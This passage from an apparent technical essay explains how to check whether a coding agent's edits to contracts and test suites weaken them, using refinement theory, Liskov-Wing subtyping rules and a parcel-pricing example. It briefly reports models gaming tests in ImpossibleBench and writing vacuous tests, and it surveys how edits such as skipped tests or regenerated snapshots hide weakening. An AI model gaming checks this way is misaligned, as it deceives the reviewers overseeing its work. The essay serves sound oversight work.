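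Miracles can also appear by accident. Morgan and colleagues give the example of a programmer who wants to set x to 0 and decides that the last step will be to copy y into x. The step before must then set y to 0, but the task allows changes only to x. The laws of refinement permit this design, yet nobody can write the missing step. Meyer and Weber report that Shaoying Liu criticised Morgan's laws for allowing a specification that some program can meet to be refined into one that no program can. Meyer and Weber's own theory also counts this as a refinement, but they reserve the word "implementation" for a refinement that can be satisfied.

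A refinement check therefore needs a second check that the specification permits at least one output for every input it covers. In the pricing table, no cell may be empty. "No result" must not count as an output. If it did, a function that hangs on class 2 would satisfy both contradictory assertions, since it never returns a price that violates either one.

A contradiction in the precondition has the opposite effect. If the precondition requires w to be both 1 and 2, the contract covers no inputs and guarantees nothing. The refinement check flags this edit as a weakening, but it misses a contradiction in the postcondition.

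Meyer proves that if some program can satisfy a refinement of a specification, then the specification itself is satisfiable. Later refinements can therefore never remove a contradiction. Once class 2 has no permitted price, any refinement must leave it without one, and only a weakening or an incomparable edit can restore a price. If every edit in a series is a refinement, it's enough to check the final version, because if some program can satisfy that version, every earlier one was satisfiable too.

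Running ordinary tests can miss the contradiction between the two assertions. A function that always returns the same price for class 2 must fail one of them, but a function that returns 3 on the first call and 2 on the second passes both. Some of OpenAI's models used this trick in *ImpossibleBench*. Comparing the two assertions exposes the contradiction without running any code.

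## Liskov's substitution rules applied to an edited contract

The pricing function has only twelve possible input-output pairs, so a checker can list them all. A function that accepts any whole number has infinitely many, so a checker has to compare the formulas in the two contracts instead. The best-known rules for this comparison come from object-oriented programming, in which a type describes a kind of object and its operations, called methods. A subtype is a more specific kind that a program may use wherever it expects the general one.

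In *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, Liskov and Wing (1994) asked what a subtype must guarantee so that a program can safely use it in place of its supertype. A compiler can check that the subtype has the right methods and argument types, but this rules out very little. A stack and a queue might both have a "put" method that adds an item and a "get" method that removes one, so a compiler could accept either in place of the other. But a stack returns the newest item and a queue returns the oldest, so a program that expects one will probably behave incorrectly with the other.

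Liskov and Wing require that anything that can be proved about a type's objects from its specification also be true of objects of its subtypes. For example, a stack is a subtype of a "bag", a collection whose get method may remove any item. A stack always removes the newest item, which the bag's specification allows, so a program that works with every bag also works with a stack.

### The edited contract as a subtype

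When an agent edits a contract, we can treat the old contract as the general type's and the new one as the subtype's. The clients are the other parts of the program that call the function and rely on the old contract. In the parcel example, the billing code calls price(w) and may assume that class 2 costs 3.

Liskov and Wing give two rules for a method's conditions:

- Precondition rule: the old precondition must imply the new one.
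- Postcondition rule: the new postcondition must imply the old one.

The first rule requires the new contract to cover every call that the old one covered. The second requires it to permit only results that callers already had to expect. Changing the requirement to price(2) ≠ 0 passes the first rule but fails the second, because the new postcondition allows a price of 1 and the old one did not.

To apply the rules, a checker needs a mapping between the corresponding parts of the two versions. Liskov and Wing use an "abstraction function", which translates each value of the subtype into a value of the general type. When the subtype is a stack and the general type is a bag, the function discards the order of the items. They also map the method names, so the stack's "push" corresponds to the bag's "put".

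Most contract edits can be checked without a translation from the new contract's terms to the old ones. But if an agent renames `price` to `quote`, or makes it return pence instead of price levels, a checker without a translation will treat the old promises as deleted. Someone other than the agent should approve the translation, because a bad one can hide a weakening. For example, if it mapped both 200p and 300p to price level 3, a cut from 300p to 200p would pass the check.

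*Behavioral Subtyping, Specification Inheritance, and Modular Reasoning* (Leavens and Naumann, 2015) proves, for a Java-like language, that programmers can safely reason about a call from the general type's contract alone if and only if the subtypes' contracts refine it. When a contract is edited, this means that nobody has to recheck the callers if the new contract refines the old one. If it doesn't, the edit could break some program that relied on the old contract, though not necessarily one in the project.

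### Narrowing a precondition weakens the contract

Suppose the delivery firm has a second function that takes a parcel's measured weight n in grams and returns the billed weight r. Its contract requires n ≥ 0 and ensures r ≥ n, so the firm never bills for less than the measured weight. An agent finds that the function fails when the scale reads 0 and changes the precondition to n > 0.

Changing the precondition from n ≥ 0 to n > 0 weakens the contract, though the agent could truthfully describe the edit as stricter input validation. The new precondition is stronger because fewer numbers satisfy it, but the contract no longer guarantees a result of at least 0 when n is 0. A function that returns −50 or crashes on that input meets the new contract. The edit violates the precondition rule because 0 satisfies the old precondition but not the new one.

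The wording is confusing because a precondition restricts the caller, while a postcondition restricts the function. A stricter precondition therefore requires less of the function. If the rest of the contract stays the same, the four basic edits have the following effects.

| Edit | The condition becomes | The contract becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the precondition | stronger | weaker |
| Broaden the precondition | weaker | stronger |
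| Tighten the postcondition | stronger | stronger |
| Loosen the postcondition | weaker | weaker |

A reviewer who reads "strengthened the precondition" in an agent's summary should therefore look for inputs that the contract no longer covers.

### Two versions of the postcondition rule

Suppose the agent makes the billing-weight function accept every n, including the negative readings that a badly calibrated scale can produce. The new contract requires nothing and ensures "if n ≥ 0, then r ≥ n". Callers with a valid weight have the same guarantee as before. Under total correctness, the new contract is stronger because the function must also return a value for negative readings, where the old contract allowed it to crash.

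Liskov and Wing's postcondition rule nevertheless rejects the edit, because the new postcondition doesn't imply the old one. If n = −3 and r = −10, the new postcondition holds, since it doesn't constrain r when n is negative, but the old postcondition r ≥ n is false. However, no caller could have relied on the result, because the old contract never covered a reading of −3.

A guarded version of the rule fixes this by requiring that the old precondition and the new postcondition together imply the old postcondition. A checker can then assume n ≥ 0 and combine it with the new postcondition to derive r ≥ n. The table applies both versions of the rule to four edits of the original contract.

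| New contract | Precondition rule | Plain postcondition rule | Guarded postcondition rule | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires n > 0, ensures r ≥ n | fails at n = 0 | passes | passes | weaker |
| Requires nothing, ensures "if n ≥ 0, then r ≥ n" | passes | fails at n = −3, r = −10 | passes | stronger |
| Requires n ≥ 0, ensures r = n | passes | passes | passes | stronger |
| Requires nothing, ensures r ≥ 0 | passes | fails at n = 5, r = 0 | fails at n = 5, r = 0 | incomparable |

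The last contract covers more inputs, but it lets the firm bill a five-gram parcel as weightless. If an edit fails the rules, a checker applies them again with the old and new contracts swapped to find out whether the new contract is weaker than the old one or incomparable to it.

Liskov and Wing's 1994 paper and its 1999 revision, *Behavioral Subtyping Using Invariants and Constraints*, both give the plain version, although people often credit them with the guarded one. Toth, in *Behavioral subtyping through typed assertions*, traces the guarded version to a 2000 paper by Chen and Cheng and a 2001 textbook by Liskov.

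The guarded version is better for checking an agent's edits. Together with the precondition rule, it matches Meyer's definition of refinement and, when each contract has a single precondition and postcondition, the more general condition in Leavens and Naumann's *An Illustrated Guide to the Model Theory of Supertype Abstraction*. The plain version is safe, since any edit that passes it also passes the guarded one, but it raises false alarms whenever an agent extends a function to new inputs and gives them a weaker postcondition.

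*Relaxing Behavioural Inheritance* (Amálio, 2013) attributes the two versions of the rule to two meanings of a precondition. If the precondition marks the limit of a contract, anything may happen outside it, and the guarded rule is right. If the operation refuses to run outside its precondition, callers may rely on the refusal, and the guard no longer makes sense. Amálio places Liskov and Wing's rules with the second reading. A firm that wants its function to refuse negative weights can avoid the ambiguity by making an error a required result in the postcondition.

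The guard also has to refer to the state before the call. Suppose a method requires a non-empty queue, removes the first parcel and must return it. If the queue held one parcel, it is empty after the call. A checker that evaluated "the queue is non-empty" then would get false and wrongly accept any result. The Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation for writing contracts as comments in Java programs, has an `\old` operator that refers to the earlier state.

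### Errors, side effects and changes over time

A method can also end by signalling an exception, an error that the caller must handle. Liskov and Wing's exception rule allows the subtype's method to signal only exceptions that the original could signal, because a caller can't be expected to handle an unknown one. If an agent can't get class 2 to work and edits the pricing contract to permit a "price unavailable" error, the edit breaks this rule.

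Removing an exception can break a caller too. In their 1999 revision, Liskov and Wing consider 32-bit and 64-bit integers. Adding two 32-bit integers can cause an overflow error where the 64-bit version would return the sum. The 64-bit type can't replace the 32-bit one, because a program may depend on that error. The postcondition rule catches this if the old contract says when the error must occur. The exception rule doesn't, because it only limits new exceptions.

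An agent can remove a required error by narrowing the precondition. Suppose the pricing contract covers every w and requires an error for anything except 0, 1 and 2. The agent then moves "w is 0, 1 or 2" into the precondition. The contract still lists the valid classes, but it no longer specifies what price(7) must do, so the function could return 0 and the parcel would ship at the lowest price. This edit violates the precondition rule because it narrows the inputs the contract covers.

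The postcondition rule covers side effects. In Liskov and Wing's notation, a "modifies" list names the objects that a method may change, and the method must leave everything else unchanged. Adding an item to the list therefore weakens the contract. If the pricing contract lists nothing and an agent adds the customer's account, the function is now allowed to change the account while calculating a price.

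Objects that last between calls need two further rules. An invariant is a condition that holds in every state callers can observe, such as a bag never containing more items than its limit. A constraint relates an earlier state to a later one, for example by requiring that the limit never change. The subtype's invariant must imply the original invariant, and its constraint must imply the original constraint.

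The rules for individual methods can miss a broken constraint. Liskov and Wing describe a window whose "move" method requires a direction up and to the right. That contract implies that the window never moves left or down. A new version drops the precondition and allows any direction. The precondition rule permits this change because the method accepts more calls, but a program that relied on the window's path can now fail if another part of the program moves the window left.

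Suppose a firm's price list has a "raise" method that requires a positive amount and adds it to a price, and a quoting program relies on prices never falling. If an agent removes the precondition, a colleague can lower a price by passing −1. A checker that compared only preconditions and postconditions would accept the edit. If the contract contains the constraint "prices never fall", the new method violates it, and deleting the constraint would break the constraint rule.

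This protection covers only written constraints. In their 1994 paper, Liskov and Wing also offer a version without explicit constraints. It requires that the old and new preconditions be equal and that existing methods could have produced any change an added method makes. That version rejects the new window. Their 1999 revision keeps only the version with explicit constraints, which they consider simpler.

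Amálio is more lenient than Liskov and Wing about added methods. In one of his examples, a new "reset" method empties a queue. He considers it harmless because a program that expects the original queue never calls it. Liskov and Wing disagree because two parts of a program can share an object, so the part that knows about reset can empty the queue while the other part still expects to find its items there. For a coding agent working in a large project, sharing is common enough that the stricter view seems safer.

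Constraints of this kind compare states of an object, so they don't specify the order in which a program must act. *Context-aware Trace Contracts* (Hähnle, Kamburjan and Scaletta, 2023) extends Liskov's principle to contracts over whole sequences of events. In one example, the contract for a procedure that works on a file can specify that the file was opened beforehand and that the caller will close it afterwards.

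### What happens when a tool merges the contracts

Some contract tools make every subtype conform by combining its contract with the supertype's. In the programming language Eiffel, a method accepts a call if either precondition holds, and it must then satisfy both postconditions. Toth points out that the combined contract passes the plain rules whatever the developer wrote in the subtype.

Suppose a subtype of the billing-weight function has the precondition n > 0. Eiffel combines this with the original n ≥ 0 to get n ≥ 0. A call with a weight of 0 then goes ahead, although the subtype's author excluded 0 and may not have written code for it. Toth calls this an "unsafe execution". If the function then returns −50, the tool reports a broken postcondition. This report points to the code, but the mistake is in the contract, which should not have excluded 0.

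Findler, Latendresse and Felleisen (2001) found in *Behavioral Contracts and Behavioral Subtyping* that when a subtype's contract didn't conform, none of the contract-monitoring tools then available correctly identified who was to blame. Toth's remedy is to accept a call only if it satisfies both the precondition the caller can see and the method's own precondition. In the example, the call with 0 would fail immediately and expose the bad contract.

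JML combines contracts more carefully than Eiffel. Both accept a call if either precondition holds, but JML requires the method to satisfy only those postconditions whose preconditions held before the call. Leavens and Naumann proved that subtypes that inherit contracts this way conform. OpenJML, which checks Java programs against JML contracts, combines contracts this way.

In their guide, Leavens and Naumann compare having the tool combine contracts automatically with the view of Findler and Felleisen, who would leave the developer responsible for writing a conforming contract and have the tool check it. Checking may mean more work for the developer, but everyone can see which contract applies. When the tool combines contracts, developers have to understand how it builds the contract it enforces.

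Combining the old contract with an agent's edited version would protect callers but hide weakening edits from a reviewer. The promise about a weight of 0 would stay in force, but every edit would appear to conform, including the one that tried to remove that promise. A checker should therefore compare the old contract with the text the agent wrote, before any tool combines them.

Ordinary contract inheritance works between types in the current version of a program, so it doesn't protect against edits that weaken a contract. If an agent edits the general type's contract, the subtypes inherit the edited text, and the tool has no record of the original.

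Combining contracts also fails when the firm has intentionally changed a requirement. If the old contract requires price(2) = 3 and the new one requires price(2) = 2, the combined contract requires both. A tool that merged every edit with the old contract would therefore turn an authorised price change into a contradiction. Leavens and Naumann give a similar case, in which one contract requires a method to return the lower end of an interval and another requires it to return the upper end. No program can satisfy both unless the ends are equal.

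### The bounded queue and the charge of strictness

Liskov and Wing admit that their requirement is "very strong" and might rule out useful subtypes. After working through examples, they conclude that it matches what programmers want, with some surprises. For instance, a bag that holds at most 20 items is not a subtype of a bag that holds billions, because a program can add a twenty-first item to the large bag but not to the small one.

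Amálio considers such rules over-restrictive, giving a queue as an example. The general queue has a "join" method that adds an item and has no precondition, so its precondition is simply "true". The bounded queue has a maximum length, and its join requires that the queue not be full. Textbooks on object-oriented programming often present the bounded queue as a special kind of general queue, but it fails the precondition rule because "true" doesn't imply "the queue is not full".

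The objection applies to edits because an agent often has good reason to add a limit. Memory is finite, so every real queue has a maximum length, whether or not its contract states one. A rule that rejects an edit adding this limit seems to keep an unrealistic contract when a more accurate one is available.

A defender of the rule can reply that the edit does affect callers. Amálio himself calls the failure reasonable and compares it to replacing car brakes that work "in any circumstance" with brakes that work only below 160 km/h. A program that adds parcels without checking for space worked under the old contract and can lose a parcel under the new one. Even if the limit is a good idea, someone has to find those callers and decide what they should do when the queue is full.

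Liskov and Wing address this by writing the general contract to allow variation. Their bag has a limit, but the general contract leaves it unspecified, so callers must be prepared for failure when they add an item. Bags with limits of 20, 150 or several billion then all conform. The firm could write its queue contract the same way, with a join method that either adds the parcel or reports that the queue is full.

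This works well for a new contract, but it doesn't justify an edit to an existing one. If the old contract promised that join always succeeds, rewriting it to allow a "full" report is itself a weakening. Either the designers have to foresee the variation, as Liskov and Wing acknowledge, or someone entitled to change the requirement has to approve the looser version.

Amálio proposes relaxing the rule instead. If the general queue is an "abstract" class, meaning that every actual queue belongs to one of its subtypes, he would drop the precondition rule and keep the postcondition rule, so the bounded queue would conform. He calls this relaxation "perhaps more controversial" and warns against relying on the abstract class's precondition to know when its subtypes will accept a call. Callers therefore lose the promise that join always works. That may suit a designer whose callers already know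 about the limit, but for an edited contract it would let the agent withdraw the promise that the check is meant to protect.

A better argument for leniency is that an edit may break possible callers without breaking any actual ones. Leavens and Naumann's result concerns every program that someone could write against the old contract, but a small private project may have only three callers, none of which ever queues more than ten parcels. A limit of a thousand would break none of them. An agent could support the edit by listing the three calls and showing that each respects the limit. A reviewer could reasonably accept that evidence, although a later caller that adds parcels without limit would need a fresh check. The maintainers of a published library can't make such a list because they can't see most of the callers, so the strict rule is the sensible default there.

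## Reading a test suite as a specification

Few projects have written contracts, so a checker will usually have to compare two versions of a test suite instead. Liskov and Wing's rules don't apply to a suite because it has no precondition or postcondition, but we can define what it specifies as the set of all programs that pass it. A new suite refines the old one if every program that passes the new suite also passes the old one. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) likewise defines a requirement as the set of systems that satisfy it and orders requirements by inclusion.

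For most of the pricing examples, comparing sets of programs gives the same result as comparing sets of input-output pairs. The results can differ when a test relates several calls. Suppose a suite's only assertion is price(1) ≤ price(2). No single pair violates it, since class 1 may cost 3 as long as class 2 does too. A checker that listed permitted pairs would therefore list all twelve and report that the suite requires nothing, even though only 40 of the 64 possible pricing functions pass.

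### Counting the functions that pass

Four of the 64 functions pass the original suite. The table shows what happens to that number after six edits.

| Edit | Assertions | Functions that pass | How many of the original 4 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 4 | |
| Change price(2) = 3 to price(2) ≠ 0 | 2 | 12 | 4 | weaker |
| Delete price(2) = 3 | 1 | 16 | 4 | weaker |
| Add price(0) = 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | stronger |
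| Add price(2) > 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | equivalent |
| Change price(2) = 3 to price(2) = 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | incomparable |
| Replace price(2) = 3 with price(0) = 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | incomparable |

Neither of the last two edits changes the number of assertions or the number of functions the suite accepts, so a checker has to compare the sets of accepted functions before and after the edit.

Counting assertions can mislead even when an agent only adds tests. In a task from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes incoming mail. The test's three assertions all still hold if the function's body is replaced with `return 0`.

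### Comparing inputs and oracles together

A test combines an input with a rule for judging the result, and an edit can change either. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, treat the rule, or oracle, as a separate function that takes a test and a program and returns pass or fail. One oracle has at least as much "power" as another on a set of tests if every test that passes under the first also passes under the second. If this holds for every program, the suite with the first oracle refines the suite with the second. Adding assertions never lowers an oracle's power on any set of tests.

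Otherwise, the comparison can depend on the tests. In an example from Staats and colleagues, a program assigns a wrong value to x when its input is true and to y when its input is false. One oracle checks x and the other checks y, so only the first catches a fault on a test with a true input, and only the second does on a test with a false input.

An edit that changes both the input and the assertion can look stricter than it is. Suppose the pricing suite contains price(1) = 2 and price(2) ≠ 0, and an agent changes the second assertion to price(1) = 2. The new assertion is an exact comparison instead of a loose one, but it repeats the first assertion, so nothing checks class 2 any more and the number of functions that pass rises from 12 to 16.

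### What common edits do to a suite

If the tests run independently, loosening or removing a check either enlarges the set of passing programs or leaves it unchanged. The set stays the same if another test already makes the same check. Setting aside such duplicate checks, the last column marks the edits whose verdict still depends on code outside the edited line.

| Edit | Usual verdict | Reason | Depends on other code? |
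|---|---|---|---|
| Looser comparison or tolerance | weaker | Some results that failed now pass | no |
| Removed assertion | weaker | The remaining checks permit more | no |
| Skipped test | weaker | Its assertions never run | if the skip has a condition |
| Fewer parameter values | weaker | The test checks fewer inputs | if other code builds the list |
| Caught exception | weaker | Some errors no longer fail the test | yes |
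| Regenerated snapshot | incomparable | Current output replaces the old expected output | yes |
| Changed fixture | incomparable | The same assertion now checks a different case | yes |
| More permissive mock | weaker or incomparable | The mock accepts more calls or gives different answers | yes |
| Renamed or merged test | equivalent | The same checks still run | yes |

Removing a test's last assertion weakens the suite slightly less than deleting the test. As Milanese and colleagues point out, a test with no assertions still fails if the code throws an exception. In the parcel example, if "no result" counts as a fifth outcome for each class, the original suite accepts 5 functions. If an agent removes the second assertion but keeps the call to price(2), the suite accepts 20, and if it deletes the call too, the suite accepts 25. Humans also write tests without assertions. In the merged Java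 changes that Milanese and colleagues studied, 10.6% of the tests added by humans alone had no assertions of their own, compared with 6.4% of those added with agent involvement, though some may have kept their checks in helper functions.

If a test can fail only by raising an exception, catching that exception can leave it with no way to fail. In Python, a failed assertion is an exception, so code that catches every exception around the whole test also hides failed assertions. Code that catches one particular error around a single call hides fewer failures. The test may still fail if a later line needs the missing result, so a checker has to read the code after the call.

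Skipping a test removes its check less visibly than deleting it does. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail*, part of the manual for a popular Python testing tool, describes both markers as ways to keep a suite passing when some tests can't succeed. "Skip" stops a test from running, perhaps only on some operating systems. "Xfail" marks a test that the programmer expects to fail, for instance because of an unfixed bug. By default, an xfail test can pass or fail without affecting the suite's result, so adding the marker weakens the suite. In strict mode, an xfail test that passes counts as a failure. Marking the second pricing test as a strict xfail makes the suite accept 12 functions, the same number as price(2) ≠ 0 does, but none of them charges 3 for class 2.

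Programmers often run one test on a list of inputs, called parameters, and shortening the list weakens the suite. Even an empty list doesn't cause a failure; in an example from pytest's *How to parametrize fixtures and test functions*, the tool skips a test that receives no inputs. If the list comes from a file or another function, an agent can empty it without changing the test.

Snapshots make it especially easy to change an expected value. A snapshot is a saved copy of the program's output, and the test fails if later output differs. *Snapshot Testing*, from the manual for the JavaScript testing tool Jest, describes a command that replaces every failing snapshot with the current output. It warns programmers to fix any bugs first, or the command will record the faulty behaviour. If the pricing suite used snapshots, running that command on the faulty code would change the expected price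 from 3 to 2 without anyone typing the number. Jest also lets a test replace an exact field with "any number", which is an ordinary weakening.

Editing a fixture can change the case a test checks without changing its assertion. Suppose the second pricing test reads its weight class from a fixture and expects a price of 3. Changing the fixture from class 2 to class 0 makes the test require price(0) = 3 instead of price(2) = 3, so the new suite is incomparable to the old one. Other tests may use the same fixture, so a checker needs to find them all.

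An edit to a mock weakens the suite if the mock now accepts calls it used to reject, as when a mock card service that rejected any charge other than 300p is changed to accept any amount. If the edit instead changes the mock's response from declining the card to approving it, the test covers a different situation, and a program might handle either one correctly and the other badly. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* found that agents' heavier use of mocks persists within single projects, so a checker will need to handle these edits often.

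Renaming a test is harmless unless the testing tool finds tests by name. By default, pytest runs functions whose names begin with "test", so renaming `test_heavy` to `check_heavy` stops pytest from running it. Merging two tests is usually harmless too, although the second check now runs after the first and may be affected by data the first left behind. Parsai, Murgia and colleagues (2015) point out in *Mutation Testing as a Safety Net for Test Code Refactoring* that programmers can use tests to check a reorganised program but have no equivalent check when they reorganise the tests.

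### Inputs that no test covers

A contract can state a rule for every input, while a test usually checks only a few inputs. A refinement check on two suites can protect only what the old suite enforced, which may be very little.

Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019), in *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, show how easily a wrong program can pass. Their example is a collection that counts how many items anyone has added. Its tests run every method, but they still pass after any of these changes:

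- The equality check always answers "equal". The only test of it compares two empty collections, so the inputs can't reveal the fault.
- The emptiness check always answers "empty". Another method uses that answer, but its final result in the test happens to stay the same.
- The counter never increases. A test adds an item and checks the collection's size, but it doesn't look at the counter.

Vera-Pérez and colleagues examined 312 cases in 15 projects where the tests still passed after a method was emptied. In 63% of them, emptying the method changed the program's internal state under the existing test inputs, so the problem was mostly that the change wasn't visible to the tests or that they didn't check for it.

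A test suite also doesn't show whether any behaviour is acceptable in an untested case or nobody has considered that case. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 program fixes that had passed their tests on SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. New tests, generated to find differences from the official fix, flagged 260, including 215 that the developers' tests hadn't caught. The auditors examined 77 of the flagged fixes closely and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. A fix can differ from the official one on inputs whose correct output is unclear, or because the official fix introduced some behaviour incidentally.

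### Details that a test fixes by accident

Tests can also require too much. In a case from *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a user reported that the help text of a command-line program omitted one of its options. The official fix changed the function `usage()` to return the help text as a string, and the test checks that string. Adding the option to the text that `usage()` prints also solves the user's problem, but it fails the test.

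Flawed tests or task descriptions seem to be common in the tasks that models find hard. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. OpenAI found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests enforced one implementation choice, and others checked features that the description never mentioned. The rate for all tasks is probably lower, since OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with.

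Removing an accidental requirement weakens the suite by definition, but whether a refinement rule should allow such edits is a separate question. Staats and colleagues call an oracle "complete" if it passes every correct result, and "sound" if it passes only correct ones. An oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ is incomplete if users would accept 1.3334. Staats and colleagues assume complete oracles when they compare power, because rejecting more programs doesn't make an oracle better if the rejections are false alarms. Real suites often include incomplete oracles, so a stronger suite isn't necessarily better.

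### Tests whose result varies

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same program. Jest's manual gives the example of a clock whose output differs each time the test runs. If a suite contains a flaky test, "the set of programs that pass" could mean the programs that always pass or the programs that can pass.

Neither reading accounts for the weakening when an agent makes a test retry after a failure. Suppose a program fails a test one time in ten, independently each time. If the test may now run up to three times and needs only one pass, the chance of a reported failure drops from 10% to 0.1%, so the suite is much less likely to detect the fault. But the program's status is the same under either reading, because it can pass but doesn't always pass, both before and after the edit.

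Jest's documentation recommends replacing the real clock with one that always returns the same time. This keeps the test's result stable, but the test covers only that moment, so a program that fails at midnight can still pass every run.

The count of 64 pricing functions also assumes that a function always returns the same price for the same class, so that three calls reveal everything about it. Torabi Dashti and Basin show that without some such assumption, even infinitely many tests can't prove that a program never does something forbidden, because a tester who sees only its inputs and outputs can't rule out other behaviour.

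### Expected values taken from the code under test

Suppose an agent changes the second pricing assertion to price(2) = TABLE[2], where TABLE is the program's own price list. The comparison is still exact, but if the function looks up prices in that table, both sides of the assertion come from the same entry. The test then passes whatever the entry is, so for such programs the edit is as bad as deleting the assertion. Strictly, the two suites are incomparable, because a program that always charges 3 for class 2 but has 2 in its table passes the old test and fails the new one.

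In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) measured what such tests miss in an air traffic control simulator. One test checked that the racetrack-shaped loops aircraft fly while waiting to land had a width within 6% of twice the aircraft's turn radius. However, the test got the expected radius by calling the program's own function with the simulated aircraft's actual speed. When a mutant lowered that speed from 230 to 200 knots, the loop became 24% narrower, but the expected width shrank by the same proportion, so the test passed.

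The test checks that m/e is close to 1, where m is the measured width and e is the expected width. If a fault multiplies both by k, the ratio doesn't change, because km/ke = m/e, so testing more inputs can't expose the fault.

The program can influence a test through what Canedo calls four channels: the expected value, the width of the tolerance, a variable used to calculate the expected value (here the speed), and the code that sets up the scenario. When Canedo replaced the program's values with ones based on published aviation rules, the tests caught 21 of 46 mutants, up from 12, without any new assertions. Replacing the speed let the tests catch eight of the nine extra mutants.

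Canedo also tried the reverse edit on a healthy test, which kept its own count of how long a signal had been missing. After Canedo changed it to read the program's timer instead, the test caught 14 of 19 mutants, down from 18. A reviewer could easily approve this edit because it appears to remove duplicated code, and an agent tidying up a test file could make it in good faith.

Whether such an edit weakens the test depends on which code the test is supposed to check. One of the simulator's tests compared a terrain alert with the aircraft's vertical speed, which the program itself calculated. When Canedo mutated only the alert code, taking the expected value from another source made no difference. When he also mutated the code that calculates vertical speed, the changed test caught three more mutants than the original. The assertion was the same in both experiments, so reading it isn't enough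 to tell whether the edit weakens the test.

All of this evidence comes from one simulator, and Canedo used a language model to help write both the program and its tests. The eight extra mutants are also effectively one symptom, since the same three tests catch them all. Of the six self-derived values that Canedo found and tested, two accounted for 11 of the 12 mutants recovered. I'd therefore look more closely at a test that uses a self-derived value, but I wouldn't assume that the value weakens it. The cancellation follows from algebra, so it doesn't depend on the sample.

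A test can also contain a value that someone copied from the code when writing the test, and it keeps that value even if the program changes. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, inserted faults into 145 past changes to three Python projects, choosing faults that the projects' own tests had missed. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8–17% of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while 2.4–4.8% did the opposite. The faults were artificial, and the researchers assumed that nobody reviewed the tests.

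A refinement check would accept these fault-preserving tests, because adding a test can only shrink the set of programs that pass. Suppose the firm wants class 0 to cost 0, but the code charges 1 and an agent adds the test price(0) = 1. The number of passing functions falls from four to one, so the suite is stronger, but the only function left is wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues found that 83–91% of the fault-preserving tests still preserved their faults after several later changes to the project.

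### Why exact comparison is undecidable

A checker can try all 64 possible functions. For programs in general, however, no checker can always decide whether one suite refines another, because a test can contain arbitrary code.

No algorithm can always determine whether a new test suite refines the original. Suppose an edit makes the second pricing test run an arbitrary program Q and then require price(2) ≠ 0. If Q stops, the new suite accepts a function that charges 1 for class 2, which the original rejects, so it doesn't refine the original. If Q runs forever, the test never finishes and no function can pass. The set of passing functions is then empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so the new suite does refine the original. A checker that was always right could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is the halting problem and can't be solved by any algorithm.

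The difficulty also arises in more ordinary tests. A test might get its expected prices from a second, simpler implementation of the pricing rules. If an agent rewrites that implementation, a checker may need to determine whether the old and new versions behave the same way. That question is also undecidable in general, as Charoosaei and colleagues note when discussing mutants.

A time limit on each test blocks the argument about Q, because a test that runs too long fails. But trying every possible function is still infeasible. A function that takes one byte and returns one byte has 256 possible outputs for each of 256 inputs, so there are 256²⁵⁶ such functions, a number with 617 digits.

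Many edits are still easy to judge. If every test compares one call with a written constant, and the calls don't affect each other, a checker only has to compare the two suites' lists of calls and constants. For more complicated tests, it can return "unknown". It can also look for a program that passes the new suite and fails the old one, since one such program proves that the edit isn't a refinement. Running both suites on a sample of mutants may turn up such a program, though finding none doesn't prove that the new suite is as strong as the old one.

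## Legitimate edits that a refinement rule would reject

Even a checker that could compare any two test suites would only establish whether the new one is weaker, stronger, equivalent or incomparable. To block an edit on that basis, one also needs a reason to think that a suite should never lose strength. The argument for the simple rule has four premises:

1. A test suite expresses what the program must do.
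2. One suite requires at least as much as another if it refines it.
3. An edited suite that doesn't refine the old one drops a promise.
4. Dropping a promise is illegitimate.

If all four are true, an agent should never make an edit that fails the refinement check.

The premises about refinement are strong. If the new suite doesn't refine the old one, some program passes the new suite but fails the old one, whatever the reason for the edit. The weaker claims are that a suite expresses the requirement and that nobody may drop a promise.

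### Promises that someone may drop

Suppose the delivery firm lowers its price for class 2 from 3 to 2. Changing the assertion to price(2) = 2 drops a promise, but one the firm is entitled to withdraw.

*Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution* (Pinto, Sinha and Orso, 2012) gives examples from six Java programs. One version of the chart library JFreeChart treated every year before 1900 as invalid, and a test required it to return nothing when asked for the year preceding 1900. The next version dropped that limit, so the developers deleted the test.

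Developers also delete tests when they remove features. Commons Lang, a library of helper functions, had a test that required it to treat the decimals 2.0 and 2.00 as equal. The developers later removed that feature, along with its test, because it had a side effect. Deleting the test weakened the suite, but keeping it would have required every later version to support a feature they had decided against.

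An edit can change how a function is called without changing its results. If the firm starts delivering abroad, price(2) might become price(2, "UK"). A program that requires a country fails the old test, and one that doesn't accept a country fails the new test. A literal comparison therefore reports the suites as incomparable, even if no domestic price has changed.

### Promises that nobody meant to make

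In other cases the test suite never matched the requirement. The firm's price list may always have had 2 for class 2, and a programmer typed 3 into the test by mistake. Correcting the test is an incomparable edit, as it is after a price change. The evidence for the correction is the price list, which is older than the test, so a reviewer who looks for a recent decision by the firm won't find one.

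A test can also enforce a detail by accident. Suppose a test checks the exact text of the error message for an invalid weight class. An agent that rewords the message might loosen the test so that it checks only for the class number. This edit weakens the test suite but is probably an improvement. It would be a mistake if another program depends on the exact wording, so someone has to check whether anything does.

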